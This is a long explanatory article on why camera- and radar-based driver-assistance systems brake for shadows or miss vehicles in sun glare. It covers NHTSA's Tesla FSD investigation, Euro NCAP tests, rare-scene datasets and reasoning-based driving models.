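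KTI explains that such systems can mistake a shadow on the road, or the edge of a tunnel or overpass, for an obstacle. The tunnel portal could plausibly trigger both sensors, since it is a dark shape in the image and a large stationary object to the radar. But the first car is only presumed to have braked by itself, so the incident is an example of what KTI considers possible and not a confirmed error. The driver might have braked because of a warning light, a wrong turn or a sudden illness. Infostart's article mentions no statement from the driver or data from the car, and it does not identify the car's model or sensors.

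The second car's response is the better established part of the incident. In the same article, VERN, a Dutch association of professional drivers and transport businesses, recommends temporarily switching off assistance systems in chaotic traffic because they can brake abruptly. A driver who had followed that advice near this tunnel would have lost the function that, according to KTI, prevented the crash.

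### What Euro NCAP tests

From 2026, Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, also checks whether crash-avoidance systems work outside ideal conditions. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, by Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, explains the new "robustness layers", which are variations on the standard test scenarios. One group varies what the sensors have to detect. It includes different types of vehicle, rain, fog, dirt and ice on the car, darkness at 1 lux, glare from the sun or headlamps, and clutter such as traffic signs. The other group varies the behaviour of the driver and the other vehicle, for example its speed, position or heading.

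Perez and colleagues' list does not include shadows or tunnel entrances. The test in darkness is no substitute, because the light stays constant and the camera's exposure has time to settle, even though the road at 1 lux is much darker than the inside of a lit tunnel. Carmakers can also often use data from public roads instead of a track test to demonstrate performance in the first group. How well these layers represent bridges and tunnels will then depend on where the carmakers drive.

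Perez and colleagues measured the effect of the layers that can be tested on a track. They mounted a production camera and a long-range radar on a saloon, had robots drive it towards dummy targets, and compared each sensor's output with satellite positions accurate to 2 cm. At night, the camera detected the target much less often and measured its distance and speed less accurately. It also detected distant targets less often when their heading differed from that in the standard test. The radar's performance hardly changed in any of the conditions.

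This is clear evidence that radar can help when the light is poor, although it comes from only one sensor of each type. Perez and colleagues assessed the two separately, so they did not measure how well a combined system would perform. They expect carmakers can meet most of the new requirements by tuning the software that decides when to brake, without buying more accurate sensors. To compensate for the camera's losses at night, carmakers would presumably tune the software to rely more on the radar.

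Braking on radar alone whenever the camera's image is dark could bring back the Rogue's problem, because the car will also give more weight to the echo of a bridge at night or a tunnel portal by day. The runs used to compare the sensors all had a target to detect, so they measured misses and position errors but not false alarms. To measure how often the car brakes unnecessarily, testers would also have to drive it under bridges and into tunnels with the road ahead clear.

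## Sun glare and Tesla's Full Self-Driving: missed vehicles and late warnings

Low sun can hide a vehicle or person from a camera, so that the car doesn't brake when it should. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) struck and killed a pedestrian. CBS News identifies the place as Rimrock, Arizona, and the car as a 2021 Model Y. In October 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 after finding four reports of crashes, including this one, in which a Tesla with FSD on had entered an area of poor visibility. NHTSA described the conditions as "sun glare, fog, or airborne dust".

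By 18 March 2026, the agency had counted nine such crashes, with one death and one injury. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Just Auto says is required before the agency can pursue a recall. The number of cars under investigation rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million, partly because the new investigation includes two more model years.

NHTSA's summaries do not break the nine crashes down by condition, so they don't show how many involved sun glare. Glare also affects cameras differently from fog and dust, which block much of the light from an obstacle before it reaches the car. In glare, that light arrives intact, but far more light from the sun arrives with it.

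### How the sun hides a car

The sun is about half a degree across, so a camera with the 1,400-pixel focal length used in the earlier examples records it as a disc only 13 pixels wide. Those pixels saturate, but they would have shown only sky. The damage comes from flare, which is caused by sunlight scattering inside the lens and sometimes in the windscreen as well. Dust, a greasy film and fine scratches from the wipers can scatter light in all directions, even when the sun is just outside the camera's view, as long as it shines on the glass in front of the lens.

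The scattered light brightens the image like a veil. If it spreads evenly, its brightness is roughly

veil = s × E / Ω

where E is the sunlight reaching the camera in lux, s is the fraction that scatters into the image, and Ω is the camera's field of view in steradians, the unit of solid angle. A 1,920 by 1,080 image at this focal length covers about 0.82 steradians. If low sun supplies 40,000 lux and 1% of it scatters, the veil is about 490 candelas per square metre, the unit for the brightness of a surface.

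With the sun ahead, every vehicle in front shows the camera its shaded side. The table gives illustrative brightness values for the back of a dark car and the road beside it:

| Scattered sunlight | Back of the car | Road | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 380 | 6.3 to 1 |
| 1% | 550 | 870 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 4%, dirty windscreen | 2,010 | 2,330 | 1.2 to 1 |

The veil adds the same amount to both surfaces, so the difference between them stays at 320, but the ratio drops sharply. A detector trained on clear images may then miss the car's outline.

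Scattering is strongest close to the sun, which is often where the driving system most needs to detect obstacles. If the sun is 5° above the end of a straight road, it appears 122 pixels above the horizon in the image. A car 60 metres ahead is about 35 pixels tall and directly below the sun. If scattered light saturates everything within 160 pixels of the sun, the whole car disappears into a white patch that covers less than 4% of the image.

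A shorter exposure makes the white patch smaller, but it dims the car and the veil of scattered light equally, so the contrast between car and road doesn't improve. Sun glare can also last much longer than the change of light at a tunnel exit, where auto-exposure can recover within half a second. Someone driving west in the evening may have the sun ahead for twenty minutes.

### What NHTSA found

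FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to remove radar in 2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed NHTSA's preliminary investigation, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

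Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In these too, the system either did not detect the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The remedy depends on whether FSD lost sight of a vehicle or never detected it. If FSD was tracking a vehicle 60 metres ahead and it vanished from the images as the sun came into view, the vehicle was probably still there. The software could have kept predicting the vehicle's position for a few seconds and treated the sudden loss as a sign that the camera had failed. If glare hid the vehicle from the start, the software could have detected the danger only from the condition of the image.

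NHTSA has shifted the focus of its inquiry accordingly. In PE24031, it asked whether FSD responds appropriately to poor visibility. In the document that opened EA26002, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it concentrates on whether the system detects its own degraded state and warns the driver in time. This is a sensible test for driver assistance, because any camera will sometimes miss a vehicle in low sun, and a driver can compensate only if they know they need to.

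Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The dates suggest that the report prompted the update, although NHTSA doesn't say so. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* takes this as an admission that the update would not have helped in the other six. That is the natural reading, though Tesla may have lacked the data to judge some of the six. "Might have affected" is also a weak claim about the three, since an earlier warning prevents a crash only if the driver acts on it.

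The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Owners' complaints cannot make up for the missing data. NHTSA based its investigation of phantom braking on hundreds of complaints, but its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists none for EA26002. Unlike braking for no reason, a ten-second camera failure on an empty road gives the driver nothing to notice or report.

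Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars also can't show whether FSD is more dangerous in glare than a person driving without it, because people crash in low sun too. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD, with its other assistance functions and with manual driving. NHTSA could use those figures to calculate crash rates per mile, but a fair comparison would need the mileage driven in glare.

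### How a system can estimate what its camera is missing

The simplest check for glare is to count saturated pixels and measure local contrast. If a part of the image that normally contains sharp edges, such as the road ahead, suddenly contains none, the camera has probably lost detail there. But a fresh, unmarked road under an even grey sky also has few edges, so a fixed contrast threshold would cause false warnings.

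Bajpayee, writing for the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes ClearSightNet, a neural network that learns from examples to sort the impaired parts of each image into two types. "Occlusion" means that a region contains no usable information, for example because mud covers the lens or the sun has saturated the pixels. "Reduced visibility" means that glare, fog, heavy rain or water drops have degraded a region without blocking it completely. Low sun can produce both at once, with occlusion around the sun and reduced visibility further out.

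ClearSightNet maps these regions and calculates the percentage of the image they cover. A car could use this information to refuse to start automated driving, ask the driver to clean the windscreen, or give less weight to the detector's results for an affected region. The network takes at most about 1.3 milliseconds per image on NVIDIA's hardware, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 3 centimetres, so computing time does not prevent an early warning. Bajpayee gives no figures for accuracy.

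The percentage of the image covered would be a poor trigger on its own, because it doesn't show whether anything important is hidden. In the example above, the white patch hid an entire car while covering less than 4% of the image, whereas mud over a corner full of sky could cover far more and hide nothing important. A useful system has to compare the map with the car's intended path. It can also use evidence from outside the image, such as the time of day, the direction of travel and whether a second camera detects vehicles that the first one misses.

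### Why the detector may not notice

The detector's own scores are not a reliable warning, because they can remain confident when the image contains almost no information. Suppose a network decides whether a patch of the image shows a vehicle by adding up evidence and converting the total into a probability:

P(vehicle) = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − evidence))

The 3 reflects how rarely a patch showed a vehicle in the training images. In a clear image, a car's outline, lights and tyres might provide evidence of 8, which gives a probability of 99%. If glare reduces the evidence to 1, the probability falls to 12%. If glare removes all the evidence, the network gives a 95% probability that the patch contains no vehicle, based only on how rare vehicles were in training.

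An empty road and a hidden car can therefore produce the same output. Training on washed-out images helps only if they include hidden vehicles, and people can't label those vehicles without other information, such as lidar or images taken a moment earlier. A separate network like ClearSightNet avoids this problem because people can label where an image is washed out without knowing what is behind the glare.

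Tesla has not published how its networks score glare-filled images, so it is unclear whether this happened in the nine crashes. NHTSA found that FSD missed vehicles without giving an early alert. That is consistent with this explanation, but a degradation detector with too high a threshold would produce the same pattern.

### How early a warning has to come

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle hidden by glare. The car needs 39 metres to stop under hard braking. A driver who is watching the road and reacts in 1.5 seconds covers another 38 metres before braking, so the warning must come when the stopped vehicle is at least 77 metres away, or 3.1 seconds at that speed. A driver who takes 4 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking needs 139 metres, or 5.6 seconds.

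If the warning comes one second before impact, neither driver brakes before the collision. Even with two seconds' warning, the attentive driver brakes for only the last 12 metres and hits the vehicle at about 74 km/h. The car could give the driver more time by slowing as soon as the image deteriorates. At 15 m/s, the slower-reacting driver would need only 74 metres to stop.

The driver also has to notice the warning. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons, and for any studies of the effect on drivers, in a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. Tesla may have had a good reason, because drivers would soon learn to ignore a chime that sounded every time the sun came out from behind a building. But a silent yellow message does little for drivers who are looking away, and they need the most time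 to react.

NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognise a visibility problem after it comes into view, then to alert the driver, and then to switch FSD off. If recognition takes most of the time, Tesla needs a better degradation detector. If the system recognises the problem early but waits before alerting the driver, a change to the alert rule might be enough.

NHTSA also asked whether changes that Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility affected how often the system missed real objects. A developer can easily reduce needless braking in low sun by requiring stronger evidence of an obstacle, but a car hidden by glare provides only weak evidence, so the system may miss it.

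### What "direct photon count" could recover

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the loss of performance in glare. Tesla says this capability bypasses the usual image processing and gives the neural network values directly from the sensor.

An ordinary camera sensor already produces values close to a photon count, so "photon counting" doesn't require a new kind of sensor. Any gain would come from skipping the image processor's compression.

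Suppose the back of a dark car has a brightness of 60 and the shaded road behind it 70. The 1% veil raises these values to 550 and 560, which differ by less than 2%. If the image processor divides a million-to-one brightness range into 256 levels spaced by equal ratios, each level is 5.6% brighter than the last. Both surfaces will then usually get the same level, so the edge disappears from the processed image, although the sensor's original values can still contain it.

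Noise limits how much of this detail the network can use. If a pixel catches ten photons for each unit of brightness, the two surfaces give 5,500 and 5,600 photons. Each count varies randomly by about 74 photons, so comparing one pixel from each surface barely reveals the difference of 100. Averaging 100 pixels on each side reduces the variation to about 7 and makes the edge clear. Tesla's claim is plausible to the extent that a network combining information from many pixels could detect a car that a person looking at the finished image would miss.

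However, bypassing the image processor can't recover detail from saturated pixels. If each pixel can record at most 10,000 photons and glare near the sun adds 15,000, the car and the road both give a value of 10,000 and can't be told apart. A shorter exposure or a less sensitive pixel could prevent this, but only if it is in place before the image is captured. NHTSA acknowledges that cameras can deal with some light sources by adjusting the exposure. Tesla could reduce the saturated area considerably by combining its method with short exposures, but "eliminates" would still be too strong a word for a camera behind a dirty windscreen with the sun directly ahead.

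NHTSA has asked for tests that could show how large the improvement is. It also asked which cars and software versions use the method, and whether the method would have improved detection in each crash. One of its more important questions is whether Tesla changed the thresholds of its degradation warnings after introducing the method. Warning later is reasonable if the network can work with worse images, but if Tesla overestimated the improvement, drivers would get less warning in conditions that still hide vehicles.

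### The "Radar Saves Us" document

The fourth of 24 requests in the July letter concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had given to NHTSA during the preliminary investigation. NHTSA wrote that the document "appears particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The agency asked for internal messages about the document, the test records behind it and an explanation of how it relates to any design changes.

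Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) acknowledges that the document is not public, but argues that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis of situations in which radar detects what cameras miss. The document's title fits that guess, and sunlight does not affect radar. But the title is weak evidence, because the document could equally collect a few cases from older cars or present one engineer's proposal that others rejected. NHTSA's description is stronger evidence because the agency has the document, but the description does not show whether Tesla's tests found that radar would have helped in glare.

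Even a result in radar's favour would not by itself show that radar would have prevented one of the crashes, because radar software often gives less weight to echoes from stationary objects. Engineers would also need to know how Tesla's software would have combined the radar echo with an almost white camera image.

Besides his argument about radar's signal-to-noise ratio, Musk has defended the choice of cameras by saying that cameras and neural networks make sense because people drive with eyes and brains, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In private messages that Electrek published, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla chose cameras. Electrek replies that such radars are now common.

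The comparison with people is partly fair, because glare scatters inside the human eye too. But a driver can lower the sun visor, move their head or slow down. A fixed camera can't lower a visor or change position, so the software has to recognise the problem and slow the car or alert the driver.

Tesla's other main defence is that FSD is a supervised system. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that the driver must supervise actively and that FSD does not make the car autonomous. An attentive driver may well notice the sun before any software detects it. But NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. It also asked Tesla to assess 15 public statements by the company and Musk. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video stating that FSD struggles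 in direct sunlight. A driver who believed him would have less reason to take over in glare.

### The inquiry in December 2026

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those to 23 September. The eight include requests about "Radar Saves Us", tests of direct photon count, data on individual crashes and false braking. The August deadline still applied to the questions about alert timing, detection distance in glare and the change from a red alert to a yellow one.

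By early December, none of Tesla's answers to the letter had become public, and NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation. According to Electrek, the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean finishing this one by September 2027.

Much of the evidence may stay secret even then. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the inquiry were either fully redacted or requests for redaction. Tesla cited the risk from competitors, as it had in the phantom-braking investigation, and also argued in a December 2024 letter that others could use the material to smear its brand. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled in a case brought by The Washington Post that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software version data are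 confidential, according to *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026). Without the version data, outside researchers can't check whether a car that crashed in low sun already had the updated degradation detection system.

Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to early testers on 21 November 2026. In release notes reported in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better control of speed in bad weather. Neither is a measure of performance in glare. According to the notes, the software also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving modes. If drivers look away for longer as a result, the system will have to warn them of glare sooner.

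## Rare scenes: collecting them, and models that reason about context

Around 1990, a neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered test vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University. Other Navlab programs there sorted pixels by colour. ALVINN started with no rules about what a road looks like and learned from camera images and a human driver's steering, usually in about four minutes. According to an often repeated story, it once swerved at a bridge because it had learned to steer by the grass beside the road.

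The story comes from the network's developer, Pomerleau, whose 1992 thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, describes training the network on two miles of a four-lane divided highway. It then drove for about four miles, until it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* sets the story on city streets, but it draws on Pomerleau's memories 25 years later, so the thesis is the more reliable record.

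The thesis also supports the explanation. In the training images, the grass on the left formed a dark triangle in the upper corner. The triangle grew as the vehicle moved left, so its size was a good guide to steering, and the network gave those pixels a lot of weight. Guardrails put a bright triangle in the same corner. On 32 images with a guardrail, Pomerleau measured a steering error more than twice the average for the whole test set.

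Light did not cause the swerve at the bridge. But the network received only brightness values, so a patch of sun or shadow in that corner could have misled it in the same way.

### Making one drive cover more situations

A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of careful driving don't show how to recover from a mistake. To fill this gap, Pomerleau generated off-centre views. His program assumed the road was flat, worked out which point on it each pixel of a new view would show, and copied that point's value from the original image. It made 14 extra views from each camera image, as if the vehicle were up to 0.6 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees.

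Each view also needed a matching steering direction. The program assumed that the driver was heading for the right point on the road and calculated the arc that would reach it from the new position:

r = (l² + d²) / (2d)

Here r is the radius of the arc, l is the look-ahead distance, and d is how far the vehicle would miss the point if it drove straight on for that distance. Suppose the driver is going straight and the point is 30 metres ahead. For a view from half a metre further right, the network learns to steer left on an arc with a radius of about 900 metres.

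A network trained only on the original images soon drove off the right-hand side of a narrow path. One trained with the artificial views and a store of earlier images stayed on the path, on average 2.7 cm from the centre.

Even with the whole image shifted, the network still relied on grass, because the grass shifted too. Pomerleau therefore added a patch of different brightness to three out of four training images, or changed an existing patch, mostly near the upper corners. A network trained this way crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles before a change in the road's width confused it. Ordinary random noise had made the steering worse, because it hid the thin lane lines but left the large area of grass visible.

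The same method could teach a detector to ignore shadows, though it might then miss dark cars too.

### Why rare scenes resist testing

Suppose a car passes a tunnel exit every 200 km, and low sun shines into the exit on 2% of those occasions. The car then meets this combination once every 10,000 km. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such encounters, testers need so many encounters that a system with exactly that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through all of them:

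0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

That means about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or 30 million km of driving. If the system fails once, the requirement rises to about 4,740 encounters, or 47 million km.

The scene is far rarer if a dark vehicle has also stopped just beyond the exit. If this happens at one in 5,000 low-sun exits, a car meets the scene once every 50 million km, and collecting 3,000 encounters takes 150 billion km of driving. The conditions may not be independent, since low sun can cause the crash that leaves a vehicle standing there, but a test fleet could not collect that many encounters even if the scene were ten times as common.

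Three thousand encounters at one tunnel also provide little evidence about other tunnels, and a major change to the detector makes earlier results weaker evidence about the new version. Developers therefore search existing recordings for rare scenes, stage them on a track or generate them by computer.

### CODA: rare objects that lidar can find

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,500 real scenes with objects that ordinary training data seldom include, such as dogs and pushchairs. To qualify, an object had to be blocking the car's path or about to block it, and be either an uncommon type or an unusual example of a common type.

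Of these scenes, 1,057 came from a Chinese collection of a million scenes. A program removed the ground from the lidar data and grouped the remaining points into objects. It then discarded background such as buildings, along with any object an ordinary detector recognised. This left about 10% of the scenes for people to check. The other 443 scenes came from KITTI and nuScenes, two smaller collections in which people had already labelled uncommon objects.

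The best detector had an average recall of 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on ordinary images from the collection used to train it. This average includes very strict requirements for how well the boxes must match, and the same detector found 23.2% of the objects when an overlap of 50% was enough. More than 90% of the objects were uncommon types, so the low scores partly reflect what the detectors had learned to label. But even for common types, the best average recall was only 34.6%. These results are from 2022 and do not show how well current detectors would do.

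Li and colleagues break the scenes down by weather and time of day, but not by shadows or tunnels. For most of the collection, the selection method rules out flat shadows because it removes the ground and the shadows with it. Recall ignores false alarms, so a detector could draw a box around every shadow with little or no effect on its score. CODA can therefore reveal some missed obstacles, including dark cars that lidar detected and an ordinary detector missed, but it can't test for phantom braking at shadows.

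### Waymo's collection of difficult drives

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. The dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, recorded by eight cameras. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, but those figures multiply to about 22 hours.

Waymo selected the scenes using searches by Gemini, Google's AI model, and rules based on automatic labels for objects, maps and predicted movements. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, these methods selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then rejected about 70% of that, leaving 0.03% of the original driving.

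Waymo's 11 categories include construction sites, cyclists and debris, but none is for lighting or tunnels. Some scenes may well contain low sun or deep shadow, but the categories don't allow a comparison between shadow and normal light, whereas CULane's do.

The models predict a path for the next five seconds. For each scene, human raters score three possible paths from 0 to 10, and a program compares the model's path with them at 3 and 5 seconds. If the model's path is close enough to a rated one, it gets that path's score. At speeds above 11 m/s, close enough at 3 seconds means within 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways. Beyond these limits the score drops quickly, but the final score is never below 4.

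The table shows five entries to Waymo's 2025 competition:

| Model | Writes reasons first | Other driving collections used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Yes | 1 | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | No | 1 | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 0 | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 3 | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 2 | 7.556 |

Poutine's score is an average, so it does not mean that the model drove well in 80% of the scenes. A model that scored 10 in two thirds of the scenes and the minimum of 4 in the rest would average 8. Poutine's training also used the competition's score as the reward, so part of its lead may come from being optimized for that score.

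In this test, the models predict paths from recorded images and never control a car, so a mistake doesn't change the images that follow. Xu and colleagues chose this method because simulating the sensors realistically would take too much computing.

### Simulated and generated scenes

Pomerleau had tried simulated roads before he trained ALVINN on real ones. His program varied nearly 200 properties of the scene, including the size, direction and darkness of shadows and the position of saturated spots. After training on 1,200 such images, the network steered a van at 4 mph along a 400-metre path through a wood in sunny weather. But it often did badly when the real road differed from the simulated ones, for example by having sharper curves.

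Shifting an image sideways to create an artificial off-centre view left an empty strip at its edge, which the program at first filled by smearing nearby pixels across it. The length of the smear was closely related to the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it, but the smear was missing when the network drove by itself. Filling the strip by extending the lane lines towards the horizon instead reduced the steering error on real test images by 37%.

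A modern image generator could leave similar traces, and people might not notice them. If every generated tunnel exit differs slightly in texture from real ones, and most of the generated exits contain a stopped vehicle, a detector can learn to associate the texture with the vehicle. Also generating the same tunnels without a vehicle would remove this clue.

Generators usually learn from finished images, so a tunnel exit they produce can look convincing but have the wrong noise and saturation, as photographs darkened by software can. To test auto-exposure, a simulator has to start with the light in the scene and calculate what the sensor would record.

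Pomerleau's work is still the best evidence that artificial training data helps on real roads. Training with his artificially altered patches extended the best run on a real highway from about 4 miles to 21.2. These are single runs, but the error on real images with guardrails also fell almost to the average for all images. To run a similar test for tunnels, researchers could train two copies of a detector, one with generated scenes and one without, and compare them on recordings of real tunnels.

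### A driving model that writes down its reasons

Some newer models generate text explaining what the car should do and why, then output a driving path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, presents one of them. It is a vision-language-action model, a single system that takes in images and produces both text and a driving path.

At an overpass on a sunny day, the model would work roughly as follows. An encoder converts recent images from several cameras and data on the car's own motion into a series of numbers. A language model called Cosmos-Reason then writes a short explanation, such as "Keep speed, because the dark band is the shadow of the bridge." Finally, a smaller network produces 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values for about the next six seconds, which describe a path that a car can physically follow.

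This last network uses a method called flow matching. In training, it receives mixtures of a random value ε and the correct value a:

z = (1 − t) × ε + t × a

As t rises from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from pure noise to the correct value. The network learns the direction of that change, a − ε. On the road, the network starts from a noise value and adjusts that value in small steps in the learned direction. If the noise value is an acceleration of +1 m/s² and the correct value is −4 m/s² (braking), the steps must add up to −5 m/s².

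*Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier collections of explanations for driving decisions because they give vague reasons, such as "sunny weather", and refer to events later in the video that the driver could not yet have known about. NVIDIA's own training examples, which it calls a Chain of Causation, have to connect a specific decision with something already visible. Further training then rewards the model for reasoning that another AI model judges to be good, and for agreement between its reasoning and its path.

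*Alpamayo-R1* reports that its model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that only predicts paths. In simulated driving, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These figures cover difficult driving in general, so they don't show how much reasoning helps with shadows or tunnels. Reasoning gave no consistent advantage in Waymo's competition, where UniPlan scored higher without it than two of the three models that used it.

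### What reasoning can add to an image

Context can help a lot when the camera has recorded the scene properly. Suppose the dark band under the overpass looks 3 times as likely to be a vehicle as a shadow. The bridge and the position of the sun favour a shadow by 10 to 1, and a car ahead that drove through the band without braking favours it by 20 to 1. If these clues are independent, the combined odds are about 67 to 1 for a shadow. A model that reasons in writing could apply this reasoning to a bridge it has never encountered. But as with the context check for projected objects, it would also lower the odds given to a real van parked in the shadow.

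A model that reasons about context still can't recover detail the camera didn't record. If a tunnel mouth is completely black in the image, the model has to respond the same way whether or not a van has stopped inside. Images from a few seconds earlier may help if they show the van, and so may the brake lights of other cars.

Otherwise the model can at best detect that the camera can't see far enough and slow the car down. If the camera can see 20 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and can brake at 8 m/s², the car must drive no faster than about 14 m/s (52 km/h) to stop within that distance. But slowing from 90 to 52 km/h at every dark tunnel mouth would endanger the traffic behind, so a camera that records the inside of the tunnel would be the better remedy.

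### Whether the reasons drive the action

A written reason would help investigators of phantom braking only if it describes what made the car brake, which the design doesn't guarantee. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the network that produces Alpamayo's path can use everything the language model has processed, including the images and the written reasons. The path could therefore depend on a shadow that the written reason never mentions.

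NVIDIA's training improved the agreement between the model's stated reasons and its actions by 37%. That makes the explanations more useful, but agreement doesn't prove that the reasons caused the actions, because both could come from the same detail in the image.

A direct test would change only the text and keep the images the same. If an engineer replaces the model's output "Brake for the stopped vehicle" with "Keep speed, the dark band is a shadow", the planned braking should weaken or disappear. If it stays the same, the text had little influence. The engineer could then restore the original text and remove the shadow from the images to find out how much the path depends directly on the images.

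Delay is less of a problem. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a total delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. A car at 25 m/s travels 2.5 metres in that time, which is short compared with the 39 metres it needs to stop. A longer explanation would increase the delay. If each word took 2 milliseconds, 300 words would add 0.6 seconds, or 15 metres of travel. A separate emergency-braking system could act during this delay, but it would need its own way of telling shadows from obstacles.

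### Whether scale alone will suffice

Some evidence supports another view, that driving models need only larger networks and more data, not explicit reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* found consistent improvement as the model grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. End-to-end models can also learn from ordinary driving without people labelling every object. Even if a car met the dark vehicle at the low-sun tunnel exit only once per 50 million km, a fleet of 3 million cars, each driving 20,000 km a year, would meet it about 1,200 times a year.

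According to *Alpamayo-R1*, models trained to imitate drivers have remained brittle in rare, dangerous situations even as the models and their training data have grown. Pomerleau's thesis offers a reason. He argued that longer training might not have stopped ALVINN from relying on grass, because a network can reduce its total error by using a cue that works nearly everywhere.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 training images show bridges, and steering by the lane lines alone gives an error of 1 on every image, for a total of 10,000. Using the grass as well reduces the error to 0.9 on the 9,990 ordinary images but raises it to 50 on each bridge image. The total is then 9,491, which is lower, so training leads the model to use the grass as well as the lane lines.

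This argument is weaker for modern networks. ALVINN had only four units in its middle layer. A large network can learn to use grass where there is some and lane lines on bridges, but it still needs enough images of bridges in its training data to learn the difference. Giving rare images more weight helps, although Pomerleau warned that focusing on a network's largest errors can also teach it the human driver's mistakes.

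More data also doesn't guarantee better results. AutoVLA used two extra driving datasets and scored lower than HMVLM, which used none, though the two models differ in other ways. A large fleet also needs a way to identify which moments to save. If a car fails to detect a vehicle in the next lane and nothing happens, the recording may look like any other.

More training data should help most with shadows under overpasses. Cars pass through these shadows constantly and drivers rarely brake for them, so ordinary recordings contain a huge number of harmless examples. Recordings of a dark car at a tunnel exit are far scarcer. If the exit is completely white in all of them, the car is not visible, and even a million more such recordings could teach the network only to slow down.
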